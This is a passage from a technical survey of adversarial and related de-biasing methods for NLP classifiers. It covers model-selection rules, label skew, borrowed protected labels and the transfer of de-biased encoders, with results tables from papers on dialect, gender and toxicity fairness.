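Each de-biasing method produces many candidate models, because every setting gives a different compromise between accuracy and fairness. Han and colleagues (2023) showed that the method that performs best can depend on the rule for choosing among these models. They used biographies of people in four groups, defined by gender and economic status, and chose models on development data. The table gives the chosen models' DTO on the test data, where lower is better.

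| Selection rule | Null-space projection | One adversary | Orthogonal adversaries | Label-conditioned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest DTO | 41.9 | 39.0 | 37.9 | **36.9** |
| Highest accuracy | **41.9** | 44.6 | 44.7 | 45.4 |
| Highest fairness | 70.2 | 49.4 | **39.9** | 62.1 |
| Fairest within 5% of ordinary accuracy | 41.9 | 41.2 | **40.4** | 43.8 |
| Fairest within 10% of ordinary accuracy | 41.9 | **41.2** | 41.9 | 42.8 |

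Every method ranks first under at least one rule, so a researcher could make almost any of them look best by choosing the rule, without changing any training runs.

Selecting for fairness alone is especially risky, because a classifier that gives everyone the same answer has no TPR gap. Selecting by DTO doesn't always prevent this. Using a weak Wasserstein penalty on the tweets, Leteno and colleagues selected models with an average accuracy of 50.4% and a fairness of 99.5, although the same setting could reach 73.0% accuracy and 68.5 fairness. They attribute this to the selection rule, since an untrained classifier is inaccurate but very fair. Requiring a minimum accuracy would have excluded these models.

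Han and colleagues (2023) propose comparing whole methods instead of single models. They plot the best fairness each method achieves at every level of accuracy and calculate the area under the curve. Orthogonal adversaries scored 44.5, the label-conditioned adversary 44.0, a single adversary 43.6 and null-space projection 39.8. The differences among the adversarial methods are small, and they give no measure of spread for these scores. A developer who can't accept accuracy below some limit can calculate only the area above that limit.

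### Skewed training data

Rankings also depend on how the groups and labels are distributed in the training data. In *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness*, Han and colleagues varied this distribution and kept the test set fixed. They mixed the original proportions $P$ with balanced ones $Q$:

$$P'(y,z) = (1-\alpha)\,P(y,z) + \alpha\, Q(y,z)$$

For example, 90% of the nurses in the original biographies are women. Balancing the genders within each occupation ($\alpha = 1$) lowers this to 50%, and continuing to $\alpha = 2$ lowers it to 10%.

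With equal numbers of happy and sad tweets, the accuracy and fairness of adversarial training stayed about the same at every degree of skew between dialect and sentiment. But when 90% of the training tweets were happy, the adversarial methods became sensitive to the skew, while reweighting and one loss penalty stayed fair and had the best DTO. Han and colleagues explain that an adversary trained on very unequal groups gives a biased estimate of the group information, so training the classifier against it removes less bias.

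On the biographies, the adversarial methods were the fairest when only the gender balance within occupations changed. Han and colleagues think this is because a standard adversary doesn't use the task label, so having 28 labels doesn't make its predictions harder. Loss penalties and resampling have to handle each combination of occupation and gender, some of which have few examples.

*Fairness-aware Class Imbalanced Learning* (2021) reported a less favourable result for adversarial training on tweets with balanced sentiment. As the link between dialect and sentiment grew stronger, adversarial training kept its F-score but became less fair, while null-space projection did the opposite. Model selection may explain the disagreement, since Han and colleagues found stable results when they chose models by DTO, which takes fairness into account.

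Hate-speech datasets are also strongly skewed. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) trained classifiers on two Twitter collections and measured how often the classifiers wrongly flagged tweets in African American English (AAE). Neither collection has dialect labels, so they inferred each tweet's dialect with Blodgett and colleagues' model. They first trained the classifier normally, then alternated between training the adversary and training the encoder to make the adversary's output 0.5.

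They tested each classifier on AAE tweets from its own collection and on 20,000 other AAE tweets, all of which they assumed to be harmless. The table gives false positive rates for offensive or abusive language, in percent.

| Training collection | Test tweets | Ordinary | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDCL18 (100,000 tweets) | Same collection | 20.9 | 17.7 |
| FDCL18 | 20,000 other AAE tweets | 16.4 | 14.3 |
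| DWMW17 (25,000 tweets) | Same collection | 38.3 | 42.6 |
| DWMW17 | 20,000 other AAE tweets | 23.7 | 24.3 |

Adversarial training made the classifier fairer on the first dataset and lowered its accuracy by about one point, but it made the classifier slightly less fair on the second. Xia and colleagues point out that annotators had labeled 97% of the AAE tweets in the second test set as toxic, compared with 71% in the first. That left only 49 harmless AAE tweets, so a 4.3-point change in the share wrongly flagged as toxic amounts to about two tweets.

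That small sample can't explain why the classifier also failed to improve on the 20,000 other tweets. The training data are a more likely cause. If nearly every AAE tweet in them is labeled toxic, the encoder can hardly remove information about dialect without also removing information about toxicity, and the classifier has almost no examples of non-toxic AAE to learn from.

Xia and colleagues report false positive rates only for AAE. The lower rate on the first collection therefore doesn't show that the gap between dialects narrowed, since the rate would also fall if the classifier flagged fewer tweets of every kind.

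## Transfer experiments: protected labels taken from another dataset

Standard adversarial training needs a protected label for every training text, but most datasets have none. Privacy laws limit what companies may collect, US lenders generally may not ask applicants about their race or sex, and few people state this information on social media. A developer can instead use labels from a source dataset that has them.

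A developer can use protected labels from a source dataset to de-bias a classifier for a target dataset in two ways. The first is to train the adversary on the source texts while the classifier trains on the target texts, so the encoder learns to hide the attribute in texts other than the ones it will classify. The second is to train an attribute predictor on the source texts and use it to guess the protected labels of the target texts. De-biasing then uses the target texts, but some of the guessed labels are wrong.

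### Decoupled adversarial training

Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Decoupling Adversarial Training for Fair NLP*, trained the adversary on separate data. They split the usual objective into sums over two datasets:

$$\min_{\theta_h,\,\theta_c}\ \max_{\theta_a}\ \Big[\sum_{i \in D_{\text{main}}} L_y^{(i)} \;-\; \lambda \sum_{j \in D_{\text{adv}}} L_z^{(j)}\Big]$$

The texts in $D_{\text{main}}$ need only task labels, and those in $D_{\text{adv}}$ need only protected labels. The two datasets can be identical, overlap or share no texts. The encoder processes both. Beutel and colleagues had already given the adversary its own examples, but drew them from the same census data as the task examples.

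Han and colleagues first checked how many labels the adversary needs when both datasets have the same origin. On the Moji tweets, keeping 10% of the dialect labels (10,000 tweets) gave nearly the same trade-offs between accuracy and TPR gap as keeping all of them. With 1%, the adversary still narrowed the gap, but accuracy was lower at any given gap.

On a Twitter hate-speech dataset, with age as the protected attribute, the results stayed close to those with full labels even when only 0.1% of the age labels were used, or about 31 tweets. A network can't learn much about age from 31 tweets, so some of the improvement may come from the disturbance to training rather than from the removal of age information. The experiment doesn't include an adversary trained on randomly shuffled labels, which would have helped to separate the two effects.

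In the transfer test, the classifier was still trained on the Moji sentiment task, but the adversary was trained on race labels from the hate-speech dataset. Some of the resulting classifiers had a TPR gap near 20 points, about half that of ordinary training, at almost the same accuracy. Overall, the trade-off between accuracy and TPR gap was worse than with dialect labels for just 1% of the Moji tweets, or a thousand labels.

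Training with the borrowed labels did beat a weak baseline that replaces some of the classifier's predictions with coin flips. Halving the gap with coin flips means replacing half the predictions, which would lower an accuracy of 72% to 61%. Developers also need some dialect labels on the target dataset to measure the gap and pick out the classifiers that halved it. A developer who collects a thousand labels for this might do better to train the adversary on some of them.

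One likely reason for the weaker result is that the two sets of labels describe different things. Huang, Xing and colleagues (2020), in *Multilingual Twitter Corpus and Baselines for Evaluating Demographic Bias in Hate Speech*, inferred race by running face-analysis software on profile photos, and divided users into white and other. For 50 users from the English data, the software agreed with human annotators 90% of the time. Moji's labels come from location and wording. A Black user who tweets in Standard American English (SAE) is therefore labeled "other" in the multilingual corpus and "SAE" in Moji.

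Some clues are linked to opposite groups in different datasets. Huang and colleagues found that the n-word was more typical of white users in their data, whereas earlier work that inferred race from the text had linked it to Black users. With a single clue, this reversal doesn't matter, because an encoder that ignores the word hides the group either way. It can matter when clues combine. Suppose one coordinate of the representation records a slur and another records dialect spelling. If the source groups differ along $(1, -1)$ and the target groups along $(1, 1)$, the two directions are at right angles, so the encoder could remove the first completely and keep all of the second.

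### Whether the borrowed attribute matters

Borrowed labels may also help for reasons unrelated to the attribute. In *Transferring Fairness using Multi-Task Learning with Limited Demographic Information*, Aguirre and Dredze (2023) trained one encoder on two tasks at once. They used a fairness penalty instead of an adversary and applied it only to the task with demographic labels.

Their measure of unfairness, $\epsilon$, compares how often two groups receive a given prediction among texts with the same correct label. It is the logarithm of the largest ratio between the groups' rates, so 0 is perfectly fair and 0.33 means the rates differ by a factor of up to 1.39. The table gives $\epsilon$ between dialects for a tweet sentiment classifier.

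| Labels used for the fairness penalty | $\epsilon$ |
|---|---|
| None | 0.33 |
| Dialect, on the sentiment tweets themselves | 0.28 |
| Race, on hate-speech posts | 0.28 |
| Age and gender, on product reviews (sentiment task) | 0.23 |
| Age and gender, on product reviews (topic task) | 0.23 |
| Gender, in hospital notes (predicting death) | 0.25 |
| Gender, in hospital notes (predicting diagnoses) | 0.32 |

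Age and gender labels on product reviews improved fairness between dialects more than dialect labels did, which knowledge about dialect can't explain. Aguirre and Dredze suggest that the penalty also acts as a general regularizer, and that learning both tasks at the same time helps. The benefit disappeared when the encoder learned the tasks one after the other. Chance may also explain some of the pattern, since the differences are small and the table has no measure of spread. Aguirre and Dredze also acknowledge that they used the target's demographic labels to choose among models.

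### The part-of-speech test

Han and colleagues ran a second transfer test on part-of-speech tagging, where a model labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. They trained the tagger on 13,500 sentences of web text without protected labels, and the adversary on 156,500 reviews from the site TrustPilot, labelled with the author's age group (under 35 or over 45). The 600 test sentences also came from TrustPilot.

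They suspected that some reviews would be irrelevant to the tagger, so they filtered them. They ran the reviews through a trained tagger, fitted logistic regressions to predict age from the resulting vectors, and measured the regressions' accuracy on held-out reviews. They then trained the adversary on the reviews where age was most predictable, those where it was least predictable, or equal numbers of both.

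The ordinary tagger was 83.6% accurate, with a gap of 1.74 points between the age groups. Among the five fairest models for each filter, the median gap was between 1.57 and 1.64 points, compared with 1.70 for a random sample of reviews, and accuracy hardly changed.

These differences are too small to trust. If the sentences average 15 words and the groups are equally large, each age group has about 4,500 words, and the gap has a standard error of roughly 0.8 points. The largest reduction, 0.17 points, is about eight words. Choosing the five best models by their test results also exaggerates the gain. The appendix lists adversary weights between $10^{-10}$ and $10^{-8}$ for this experiment. Unless that is a misprint, the adversary can hardly have influenced the tagger.

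### Leteno and colleagues' Wasserstein method

Leteno and colleagues use an attribute predictor instead. They train the classifier so that its hidden vectors are independent of the predictor's hidden vectors:

1. A frozen encoder such as BERT turns each text into a vector.
2. A small network, the attribute predictor, learns to predict gender from these vectors. It trains on a source dataset if the target has no gender labels. Its weights then stay fixed.
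3. A second small network learns the task on the target texts. For each text, its last hidden layer gives a vector $Z_y$, and the predictor's last hidden layer gives a vector $Z_a$.
4. The program joins $Z_y$ and $Z_a$ from the same text to form real pairs. It then shuffles the $Z_a$ vectors to form mismatched pairs.
5. A third network, the critic, gives every pair a score. It trains to make the average score of the real pairs exceed that of the mismatched pairs by as much as possible.
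6. The classifier trains to lower its task loss plus $\beta$ times this difference in scores. On the biographies, the critic trains on 20 batches, then the classifier trains on five, and the cycle repeats.
7. After training, the developer discards the predictor and the critic.

The objective is

$$\min\ L_y + \beta\, I_W(Z_y, Z_a), \qquad I_W(Z_y, Z_a) = \max_{f}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\, f(Z_y, Z_a) - \mathbb{E}_{\text{mismatched}}\, f(Z_y, Z_a)\Big)$$

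The maximum is over functions whose output changes no faster than their input. Without this limit, the critic could enlarge the difference by scaling up all its scores. Leteno and colleagues approximately enforce the limit by keeping each of the critic's weights between −0.01 and 0.01. $I_W$ is the Wasserstein distance between the real pairs and the mismatched ones. It is zero when $Z_y$ and $Z_a$ are independent, because shuffling then doesn't change the distribution of pairs.

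The method still trains two networks against each other, but the critic works differently from a gradient-reversed adversary. An adversary receives one vector and outputs a probability for each group, whereas the critic receives two vectors, outputs an unbounded score and doesn't use group labels. Because this score doesn't level off as an adversary's probabilities do near 0 and 1, a well-trained critic can still give the classifier a useful gradient. However, a poorly trained critic underestimates the dependence, much as a poorly trained adversary underestimates leakage.

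The penalty covers everything in the hidden vector $Z_a$, not only the predicted group. When Leteno and colleagues replaced $Z_a$ with the predictor's guess of the group, fairness fell from 89.0 to 87.5 on the biographies and from 91.4 to 65.0 on Moji, only slightly better than the 61.2 from ordinary training. $Z_a$ may contain information that the guess omits, such as how strongly a tweet's wording suggests a dialect.

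### The cross-domain bound

This training makes decisions less dependent on the guessed attribute $\hat{z}$, but the developer cares about the true attribute $z$. Leteno and colleagues prove that

$$I_W(\hat{y}, z) \;\le\; I_W(\hat{y}, \hat{z}) + 2\sqrt[p]{2}\; P(\hat{z} \ne z)$$

where $p$ depends on how one measures distance. The dependence of decisions on the true attribute is at most their dependence on the guessed one, plus a multiple of the predictor's error rate. For a yes-or-no decision and two equally large groups, this implies that

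$$\text{true parity gap} \;\le\; \text{parity gap between guessed groups} + 4\,P(\hat{z} \ne z)$$

A predictor with 98% accuracy can therefore hide a parity gap of at most 8 points. At 88.5% accuracy, the limit is 46 points.

Without protected labels on the target, the developer can't measure the error rate there. The cross-domain bound replaces it with three other quantities:

$$I_W(\hat{y}, z) \;\le\; I_W(\hat{y}, \hat{z}) + 2\sqrt[p]{2}\,\Big(\varepsilon_S + \tfrac12\, d(S,T) + e^*\Big)$$

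Here $\varepsilon_S$ is the predictor's error rate on the source. The distance $d(S,T)$ measures how much the source and target texts differ for predictors of this type. Any two such predictors disagree at some rate on the source and at some rate on the target, and $d(S,T)$ is twice the largest difference between those rates for any pair. The last term, $e^*$, is the lowest sum of source and target error rates that a single predictor of this type can achieve.

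The developer can estimate the first two quantities from labelled source texts and unlabelled target texts, but estimating $e^*$ again requires protected labels on the target. The theorem also assumes that the probability of each group given a text is the same in both datasets. The name Andrea would violate this, since it is usually a man's name in Italy and a woman's in the United States. The bound also concerns demographic parity, whereas the experiments report TPR gaps.

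### Borrowed gender labels on the biographies

Leteno and colleagues tested transfer to Bias in Bios from two artificial datasets. One has 8,640 template sentences written for testing sentiment classifiers, and the other has 2,700 descriptions of people generated by a language model. For comparison, they also trained their predictor on 1% of the biographies, about 2,600 texts. In a harder test, they deleted 42 gendered words, such as "she", "father" and "queen", from the generated descriptions.

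They combined the harder test with domain adaptation. The predictor then trains to lower

$$L_z(\text{source}) + \eta\, W_1(Z_S, Z_T)$$

where $W_1(Z_S, Z_T)$ is the Wasserstein distance between its hidden vectors for source texts and for unlabelled biographies. The second term pushes the predictor to represent both kinds of text similarly. The table gives averages over five runs, in percent.

| Source of the gender labels | Predictor's accuracy on the biographies | Occupation accuracy | Fairness |
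|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | – | 82.3 | 85.1 |
| 1% of the biographies | 99.0 | 82.4 | 89.0 |
| Template sentences | 98.1 | 82.2 | 88.9 |
| Generated descriptions | 98.4 | 82.4 | 88.9 |
| Descriptions without gendered words | 75.3 | 82.5 | 86.8 |
| The same, with adaptation ($\eta = 0.5$) | 96.5 | 82.5 | 87.4 |
| The same, with adaptation ($\eta = 1$) | 98.0 | 82.4 | 88.7 |
| The same, with adaptation ($\eta = 2$) | 95.9 | 82.5 | 87.2 |

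Labels from either source worked as well as labels from the biographies themselves when the source text was left intact. When the gendered words were removed, less than half of the fairness gain remained, but domain adaptation restored most of it. Leakage stayed between 96% and 98% throughout, so an attacker could still recover gender even though the method made decisions fairer.

The best setting, $\eta = 1$, also gave the highest accuracy on the source, 81.3% compared with 75.0% for the other two settings, so a developer could have chosen it without gender labels on the target. However, the reported predictors seem to come from the point in training where accuracy on the biographies was highest, and finding that point requires those labels.

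Gender in these biographies is an easy case, because words such as "she" and "his" mean the same thing in a template sentence, a generated description and a real biography. Even in the harder test, Leteno and colleagues deleted these words from the source but not from the biographies, which is probably why adaptation could bring the predictor back to 98%. Deleting them from the biographies too would make the test harder and perhaps more realistic. Without such words, De-Arteaga and colleagues' gender predictor was right only about two-thirds of the time.

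Dialect is also harder to predict. On Moji, a predictor trained on the tweets' own dialect labels reached 88.5%. Leteno and colleagues did not test transfer on Moji because they had no other dataset with dialect labels.

### Errors in the guessed labels

Fairness doesn't rise in proportion to the predictor's accuracy. In the table, an increase in accuracy from 75.3% to 96.5% added 0.6 points of fairness, while an increase from 96.5% to 98.0% added 1.3. The 75.3% is an average over predictors whose accuracy varied widely (standard deviation 13.9 points), so a few good ones may have produced much of the gain.

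The kind of errors the predictor makes matters as well as their number. Suppose it mislabels 20% of the tweets in each of two equally large groups. If its mistakes are random, the gap between the guessed groups is 60% of the true gap. Closing the guessed gap then closes the true one, and a remaining guessed gap of 6 points means a true gap of 10 points.

Systematic mistakes are more dangerous. In this made-up example, the predictor takes 20 AAE tweets for SAE and 20 SAE tweets for AAE:

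| Tweets labelled happy | Guessed AAE | Guessed SAE | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAE | 50 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 70 of 100 |
| SAE | 0 of 20 | 30 of 80 | 30 of 100 |
| Both dialects | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 100 of 200 |

Demographic parity holds exactly between the guessed groups, but the gap between the true groups is 40 points. Real predictors probably fall between these cases. Their mistakes are likely to concentrate on unusual texts, such as AAE tweets with few dialect spellings, and the classifier may also treat those texts differently.

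Leaving out doubtful labels may be better than guessing them. *FairSplit* (2026) tested this with a different de-biasing method on photographs of faces. Without de-biasing, the parity gap was 52.8 points. With it, deleting 30% of the protected labels gave a gap of 28.0 points, about the same as flipping only 10% of them at random (28.3). Flipping 30% eliminated the benefit of de-biasing.

Tuning may explain part of the damage from flipped labels. Flipping 30% of the labels in two equal groups shrinks every measured difference between them to 40% of its true size, which weakens the fairness penalty. The experiment kept all settings unchanged, so a stronger penalty might have recovered some of the gain. *FairSplit* also includes the shuffled-label control missing from the decoupled training experiments. Shuffled labels did no better than ordinary training, so in this case the benefit came from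 the protected labels.

### FairDA's two adversaries

*Fair Classification via Domain Adaptation* (2022) introduced FairDA, which uses one adversary to improve the guessed labels and another to de-bias the classifier. The first part trains an encoder $h_1$ and an attribute predictor on the source. As in Ganin and Lempitsky's original method, $h_1$ trains against an adversary that tries to tell source texts from target texts. The second part trains a separate encoder $h_2$ and a task head on the target, against an adversary that predicts the guessed attribute:

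$$\min_{h_1,\,\text{predictor}}\ \max_{\text{adversary 1}}\ \big[L_z(\text{source}) - \alpha L_{\text{domain}}\big], \qquad \min_{h_2,\,\text{task head}}\ \max_{\text{adversary 2}}\ \big[L_y(\text{target}) - \beta L_{\hat z}(\text{target})\big]$$

The paper proves that the second part achieves demographic parity for the true groups at its optimum, even if some guesses are wrong. But the proof requires the mistakes to be random, meaning that within each true group the guess is independent of the representation from $h_2$. The paper argues that this generally holds because the two encoders are separate. That isn't convincing, since both encoders process the same text, and a tweet with few dialect spellings affects both.

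Only one of the six experiments used text. The task was to detect toxic online comments without favouring a racial group, with 11,010 comments posted before July 2017 as the source and 7,340 later comments as the target. FairDA reduced the TPR gap from 11.8 to 6.9 points and the parity gap from 10.8 to 8.5, while accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.9%. The five runs varied widely, and the reduction in the TPR gap is about two standard errors, so it is suggestive but not certain.

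The other experiments used criminal records, census data and photographs. In every case, the source and target were parts of one dataset, split by a feature such as age or date. This is a milder shift than moving from hate speech to sentiment. In one criminal-records experiment, a predictor applied without domain adaptation reduced the TPR gap from 13.7 to 7.7 points, and the first adversary reduced it to 4.2. None of the comparison methods used the target's true labels, so the results don't show how much fairness is lost by using borrowed labels.

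### Methods that need no protected labels

Text that people write about themselves can replace protected labels. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* does this on question-and-answer sites, where the task is to predict whether readers found an answer helpful. For each answer it takes the vector $x_i$ of the question and answer and the vector $u_i$ of the author's profile, and computes

$$\Omega = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i u_i^{\top}$$

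It then deletes from $x_i$ the directions that vary most strongly with the profiles. This often matched or beat the same kind of deletion with explicit labels. The method works only where authors have written profiles, and it may remove useful information. For example, a profile that mentions a degree in linguistics may help predict whether an answer about English is good.

*MABR* (Yin, Wang and Ling, 2025) needs neither protected labels nor profiles, and the developer doesn't have to decide in advance which attribute to protect. At each encoder layer, a detector predicts whether the classifier will label a text correctly, without receiving the correct label. If the detector predicts success with high confidence, the method flags the text, on the assumption that the classifier is using a shortcut. The method also flags texts that the classifier gets wrong. An adversary at each layer then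 learns to separate flagged texts from the rest, and gradient reversal trains the encoder to make the two groups harder to tell apart.

This can reduce dialect bias when dialect makes some texts easier to classify than others. If most happy training tweets are in AAE, a happy AAE tweet is easy and a happy SAE tweet is hard, so hiding the difficulty may also weaken the link between dialect and sentiment. But a tweet can also be easy because it contains "I love this". The detector can't distinguish the two cases, so the method may penalise useful information too.

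With BERT, MABR reduced the root-mean-square TPR gap from 24.3 to 13.7 points on the dialect tweets and from 13.5 to 10.1 on the biographies, while accuracy fell by 0.5 and 1.2 points respectively. It left smaller gaps than two projection methods that use protected labels, but Yin and colleagues did not compare it with an ordinary adversary that uses them. They decided when to stop training based on accuracy, which requires no group labels, but they also mention using the distance to the optimum, which requires them. They trained and tested each classifier on the same dataset, so the experiments don't show whether its fairness would carry over to another one.

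## Transfer experiments: a de-biased encoder fine-tuned on a new dataset or task

Borrowed labels still leave the developer to de-bias each new classifier separately. It would be easier to de-bias an encoder once and reuse it:

1. Train an encoder and a task head on the source dataset, against an adversary.
2. Discard the adversary and the task head.
3. Attach a new task head and train it on the target's texts and labels in the ordinary way, with no further fairness step. The encoder is either frozen or fine-tuned along with the head.

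Only the source needs protected labels for training, although the developer still needs some on the target to check the result.

Fine-tuning lets an encoder adapt to the new task, but the encoder can also relearn group information, as happened in the earlier worked example with $\lambda = 0$. Freezing the encoder prevents this, but it also stops the encoder from relearning discarded information that the new task may require.

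### New medical tasks for the same patients

Madras and colleagues ran what they describe as the first in-depth test of this design, using tabular data instead of text. The data were insurance claims and physician records for more than 60,000 patients. The protected attribute was whether a patient was over 70, and the source label was based on the Charlson Index, which estimates a patient's risk of dying in the next several years. Each of the ten new tasks was to predict whether a patient had filed a claim that year for a particular type of medical condition.

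They adapted the training to make the encoder reusable. If an encoder learns only to predict the source label, the adversary pushes it to discard everything else, including information the new tasks need. They therefore replaced the task loss with a reconstruction loss, training a decoder to recover the patient's record from the representation and the age group. They also gave the adversary the source label as an input, so training targeted equalized odds. They then froze the encoder and trained a small network on top for each new task.

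They compared this with four alternatives. The table gives the equalized-odds gap in percentage points, averaged over the ten tasks. Here, that gap is the sum of the gaps in false positive rates and false negative rates. The last column gives an attacker's accuracy in predicting the age group, in percent.

| Training | Average gap | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| New task learned directly from the records | 26.1 | – |
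| Ordinary encoder, frozen | 24.4 | 78.7 |
| Encoder trained with a fairness penalty on the source predictions | 23.2 | 78.4 |
| Encoder trained against an adversary at the output | 24.9 | 78.7 |
| Encoder trained against an adversary at the hidden layer | 15.8 | 76.1 |

The hidden-layer adversary gave the smallest gap on seven of the ten tasks, and its classifiers were only slightly less accurate than the others. (Madras and colleagues put the average improvement over direct training at about 20%, but their figures for the individual tasks imply about 40%.) Making the source predictions fair, with either a penalty or an adversary at the output, hardly helped. These results support their case for attaching the adversary to the hidden layer.

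Even so, one task still had a 44-point gap. The attacker's accuracy is also less informative than it seems, because always guessing the larger age group would be right 74% of the time. The hidden-layer adversary removed about half of the attacker's small advantage over that baseline.

The experiment tests new labels but not new data, since the source and target patients come from the same collection. The result also depends on which tasks the developer chooses, as the impossibility theorem for two tasks would suggest. Anyone reusing the encoder would have to supply the patient's age group, which it takes as an input.

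### From one toxicity dataset to another

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested the design on text with RoBERTa. They gave the adversary's loss the same weight as the task loss and transferred the checkpoint that performed best on the source task. In their main experiments, they then fine-tuned the whole encoder on the target.

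For dialect, the source was FDCL18 and the target was DWMW17, the two Twitter datasets on which Xia and colleagues had tried adversarial training. Jin and colleagues also measured bias in the same way, on 20,000 separate AAE tweets that they treated as harmless; 93% of a sample they checked by hand were clearly harmless. The table gives the percentage of these tweets that each classifier correctly left unflagged, as means and standard deviations over three runs.

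| Training | Accuracy on DWMW17 | Accuracy on harmless AAE tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Directly on DWMW17 | 91.5 ± 0.1 | 78.8 ± 0.3 |
| Directly, with an adversary | 91.1 ± 0.3 | 77.5 ± 0.9 |
| Ordinary transfer from FDCL18 | 91.3 ± 0.2 | 79.0 ± 1.1 |
| Adversarial transfer from FDCL18 | 91.2 ± 0.0 | 81.2 ± 0.2 |
| Ordinary transfer, dialect words zeroed | 91.5 ± 0.0 | 81.0 ± 0.9 |

Adversarial transfer wrongly flagged about 450 fewer of the 20,000 tweets than ordinary transfer. De-biasing directly on DWMW17 didn't work, as Xia and colleagues had also found, probably because nearly all its AAE tweets have toxic labels. The encoder de-biased on FDCL18 had learned from more non-toxic AAE tweets before it was trained on DWMW17.

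Unlike in Xia and colleagues' experiment, the improvement is probably specific to AAE, or at least to this set of tweets, and doesn't come from flagging fewer tweets of every kind. Jin and colleagues set each classifier's threshold so that its false positive and false negative rates were equal. Both rates then equal 100% minus the accuracy, so every classifier in the table should wrongly flag about 9% of the harmless tweets in DWMW17.

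It is less clear that the adversary caused the gain. In the last row, Jin and colleagues set the word vectors of about 50 words typical of AAE to zero before fine-tuning on the target, and this did nearly as well without any adversary. The same method did very badly without transfer, at 62.4%. Ordinary transfer also reached 81.1% when the source combined FDCL18 with Stormfront, a hate-speech dataset from a white supremacist forum. Adding a second source dataset thus helped as much as adding an adversary, and doing both gave no further gain.

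With three runs of each method, the advantage over direct training is well established, but the advantage over ordinary transfer is less certain because the ordinary transfer runs varied so much.

Jin and colleagues got a worse result on an easier test, in which the source and target data had the same distribution. They split FDCL18 in half, de-biased the encoder on one half and fine-tuned it on the other. They repeated the test with other datasets added to the source, including the Gab Hate Corpus, a collection of posts from the social network Gab. The figures are again accuracies on the harmless AAE tweets.

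| Source | Ordinary transfer | Adversarial transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Half of FDCL18 | 70.4 ± 2.4 | 71.1 ± 1.6 |
| Also half of Stormfront | 71.1 ± 1.2 | 76.6 ± 0.6 |
| Also half of Gab | 73.0 ± 1.5 | 76.6 ± 0.7 |
| Also half of Gab and half of the biographies | 72.9 ± 1.1 | 75.9 ± 0.8 |

Direct training on the second half scored 73.6%, so adversarial transfer from FDCL18 alone was worse than no transfer. With a mixed source, adversarial transfer came close to the 77.1% from training directly on the target half with an adversary. Jin and colleagues call this intriguing but don't explain it. It is especially puzzling because in the DWMW17 results, a mixed source made the adversary unnecessary.

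### From occupations to pronouns

Transferring to a new task is a harder test than transferring to a new dataset. Jin and colleagues de-biased an encoder for gender on Bias in Bios, then fine-tuned it for coreference resolution, the task of working out whom a word such as "she" refers to. They measured bias with WinoBias, a set of sentences in which the pronoun either fits or contradicts an occupational stereotype. The bias score is the difference in F1 between the two kinds of sentence.

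The bias score was 8.0 with direct training, 10.5 after ordinary transfer and 9.3 after adversarial transfer. F1 on the main task stayed between 76.3 and 76.7. Training on the biographies first made the coreference model more biased, and adversarial training removed about half of that increase, though this reduction is uncertain because the difference between the two transfer methods is about 1.4 standard errors. A developer who only wanted a less biased coreference model would have done better to train it directly.

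### Mentioned groups and several biases at once

In the hate-speech datasets, the attribute was whether a text mentions a group, for example with the word "Muslim". Adversarial training produced degenerate classifiers on both Gab and Stormfront, probably because hate speech is largely about groups, so an encoder that hides whether a text mentions one has to discard much of what identifies hate speech. But an encoder can hide the author's dialect and still represent what the author wrote.

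Jin and colleagues used explanation regularization for these datasets instead. Let $\phi(w,x)$ be the change in the model's prediction when word $w$ is deleted from text $x$. The method adds a penalty for each listed group word:

$$L_y + \alpha \sum_{w} \phi(w,x)^2$$

The encoder may still represent the word "Muslim", but the prediction should not depend on that word alone.

Attempts to reduce several biases with one encoder had mixed results. A disparity score measured how unevenly the classifier wrongly flagged template sentences that mentioned different groups. With Gab and FDCL18 as the source and Stormfront as the target, the score was 11.5 with direct training, 11.0 after ordinary transfer, and 8.9 after transfer with regularization for group words and an adversary for dialect. With Stormfront and FDCL18 as the source and Gab as the target, the same combination scored 21.3, compared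 with 12.4 for ordinary transfer. Replacing the dialect adversary with explanation regularization lowered the score to 12.3, so the adversary seems to have interfered with the protection of mentioned groups.

Training an encoder to reduce three biases at once was unstable. When regularization for group words and dialect was combined with an adversary for gender, the coreference model collapsed in five of six runs. The one successful run had a bias score of 4.9, the lowest in the paper, but one run is poor evidence that the combination reduces bias.

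Interference between biases also occurs with other methods. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation* (2025) applied four methods, none of them adversarial, to ten language models. Reducing bias about one of gender, race, religion or profession often worsened bias about the others.

### Freezing the encoder

One would expect freezing to preserve the de-biasing better than fine-tuning does. For the dialect experiment, it did the opposite:

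| Adversarially trained encoder, FDCL18 to DWMW17 | Accuracy on DWMW17 | Accuracy on harmless AAE tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 91.2 | 81.2 |
| Fine-tuned, with a penalty for moving far from the source weights | 91.4 | 80.0 |
| Frozen | 83.3 | 64.8 |

With the encoder frozen, the classifier flagged 35% of the harmless AAE tweets, compared with 19% after fine-tuning. Jin and colleagues suggest that freezing limits what the encoder can express, leaving it with simple but misleading clues.

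The frozen classifier was also worse overall. If the equal-error threshold worked as intended, the frozen classifier wrongly flagged about 17% of the harmless tweets in DWMW17, compared with 9% for the fine-tuned one. For both classifiers, the rate on the AAE tweets was about 2.1 times as high. Freezing may have made the classifier worse for everyone rather than more reliant on dialect, although the absolute gap between the two rates nearly doubled.

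Freezing gave inconsistent results with explanation regularization too. It lowered the disparity score from 12.2 to 7.8 when the target was Gab but raised it from 6.9 to 8.2 when the target was Stormfront. F1 on the main task fell both times.

Madras and colleagues had trained their encoder to preserve each patient's whole record, which is probably why it did much better when frozen than Jin and colleagues' encoder, which had learned only what toxicity detection on FDCL18 required. A developer who plans to freeze an encoder should therefore include a reconstruction loss or train it on a broad range of tasks.

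### Why some de-biasing survives fine-tuning

Jin and colleagues offer an explanation based on gradients. During fine-tuning on the target, a step with learning rate $\mu$ changes the importance $\phi$ of a group word by approximately

$$\Delta\phi \approx -\mu\, \nabla\phi \cdot \nabla L_{\text{target}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad |\Delta\phi| \lesssim \mu\, \lVert\nabla\phi\rVert\, \lVert\nabla L_{\text{target}}\rVert$$

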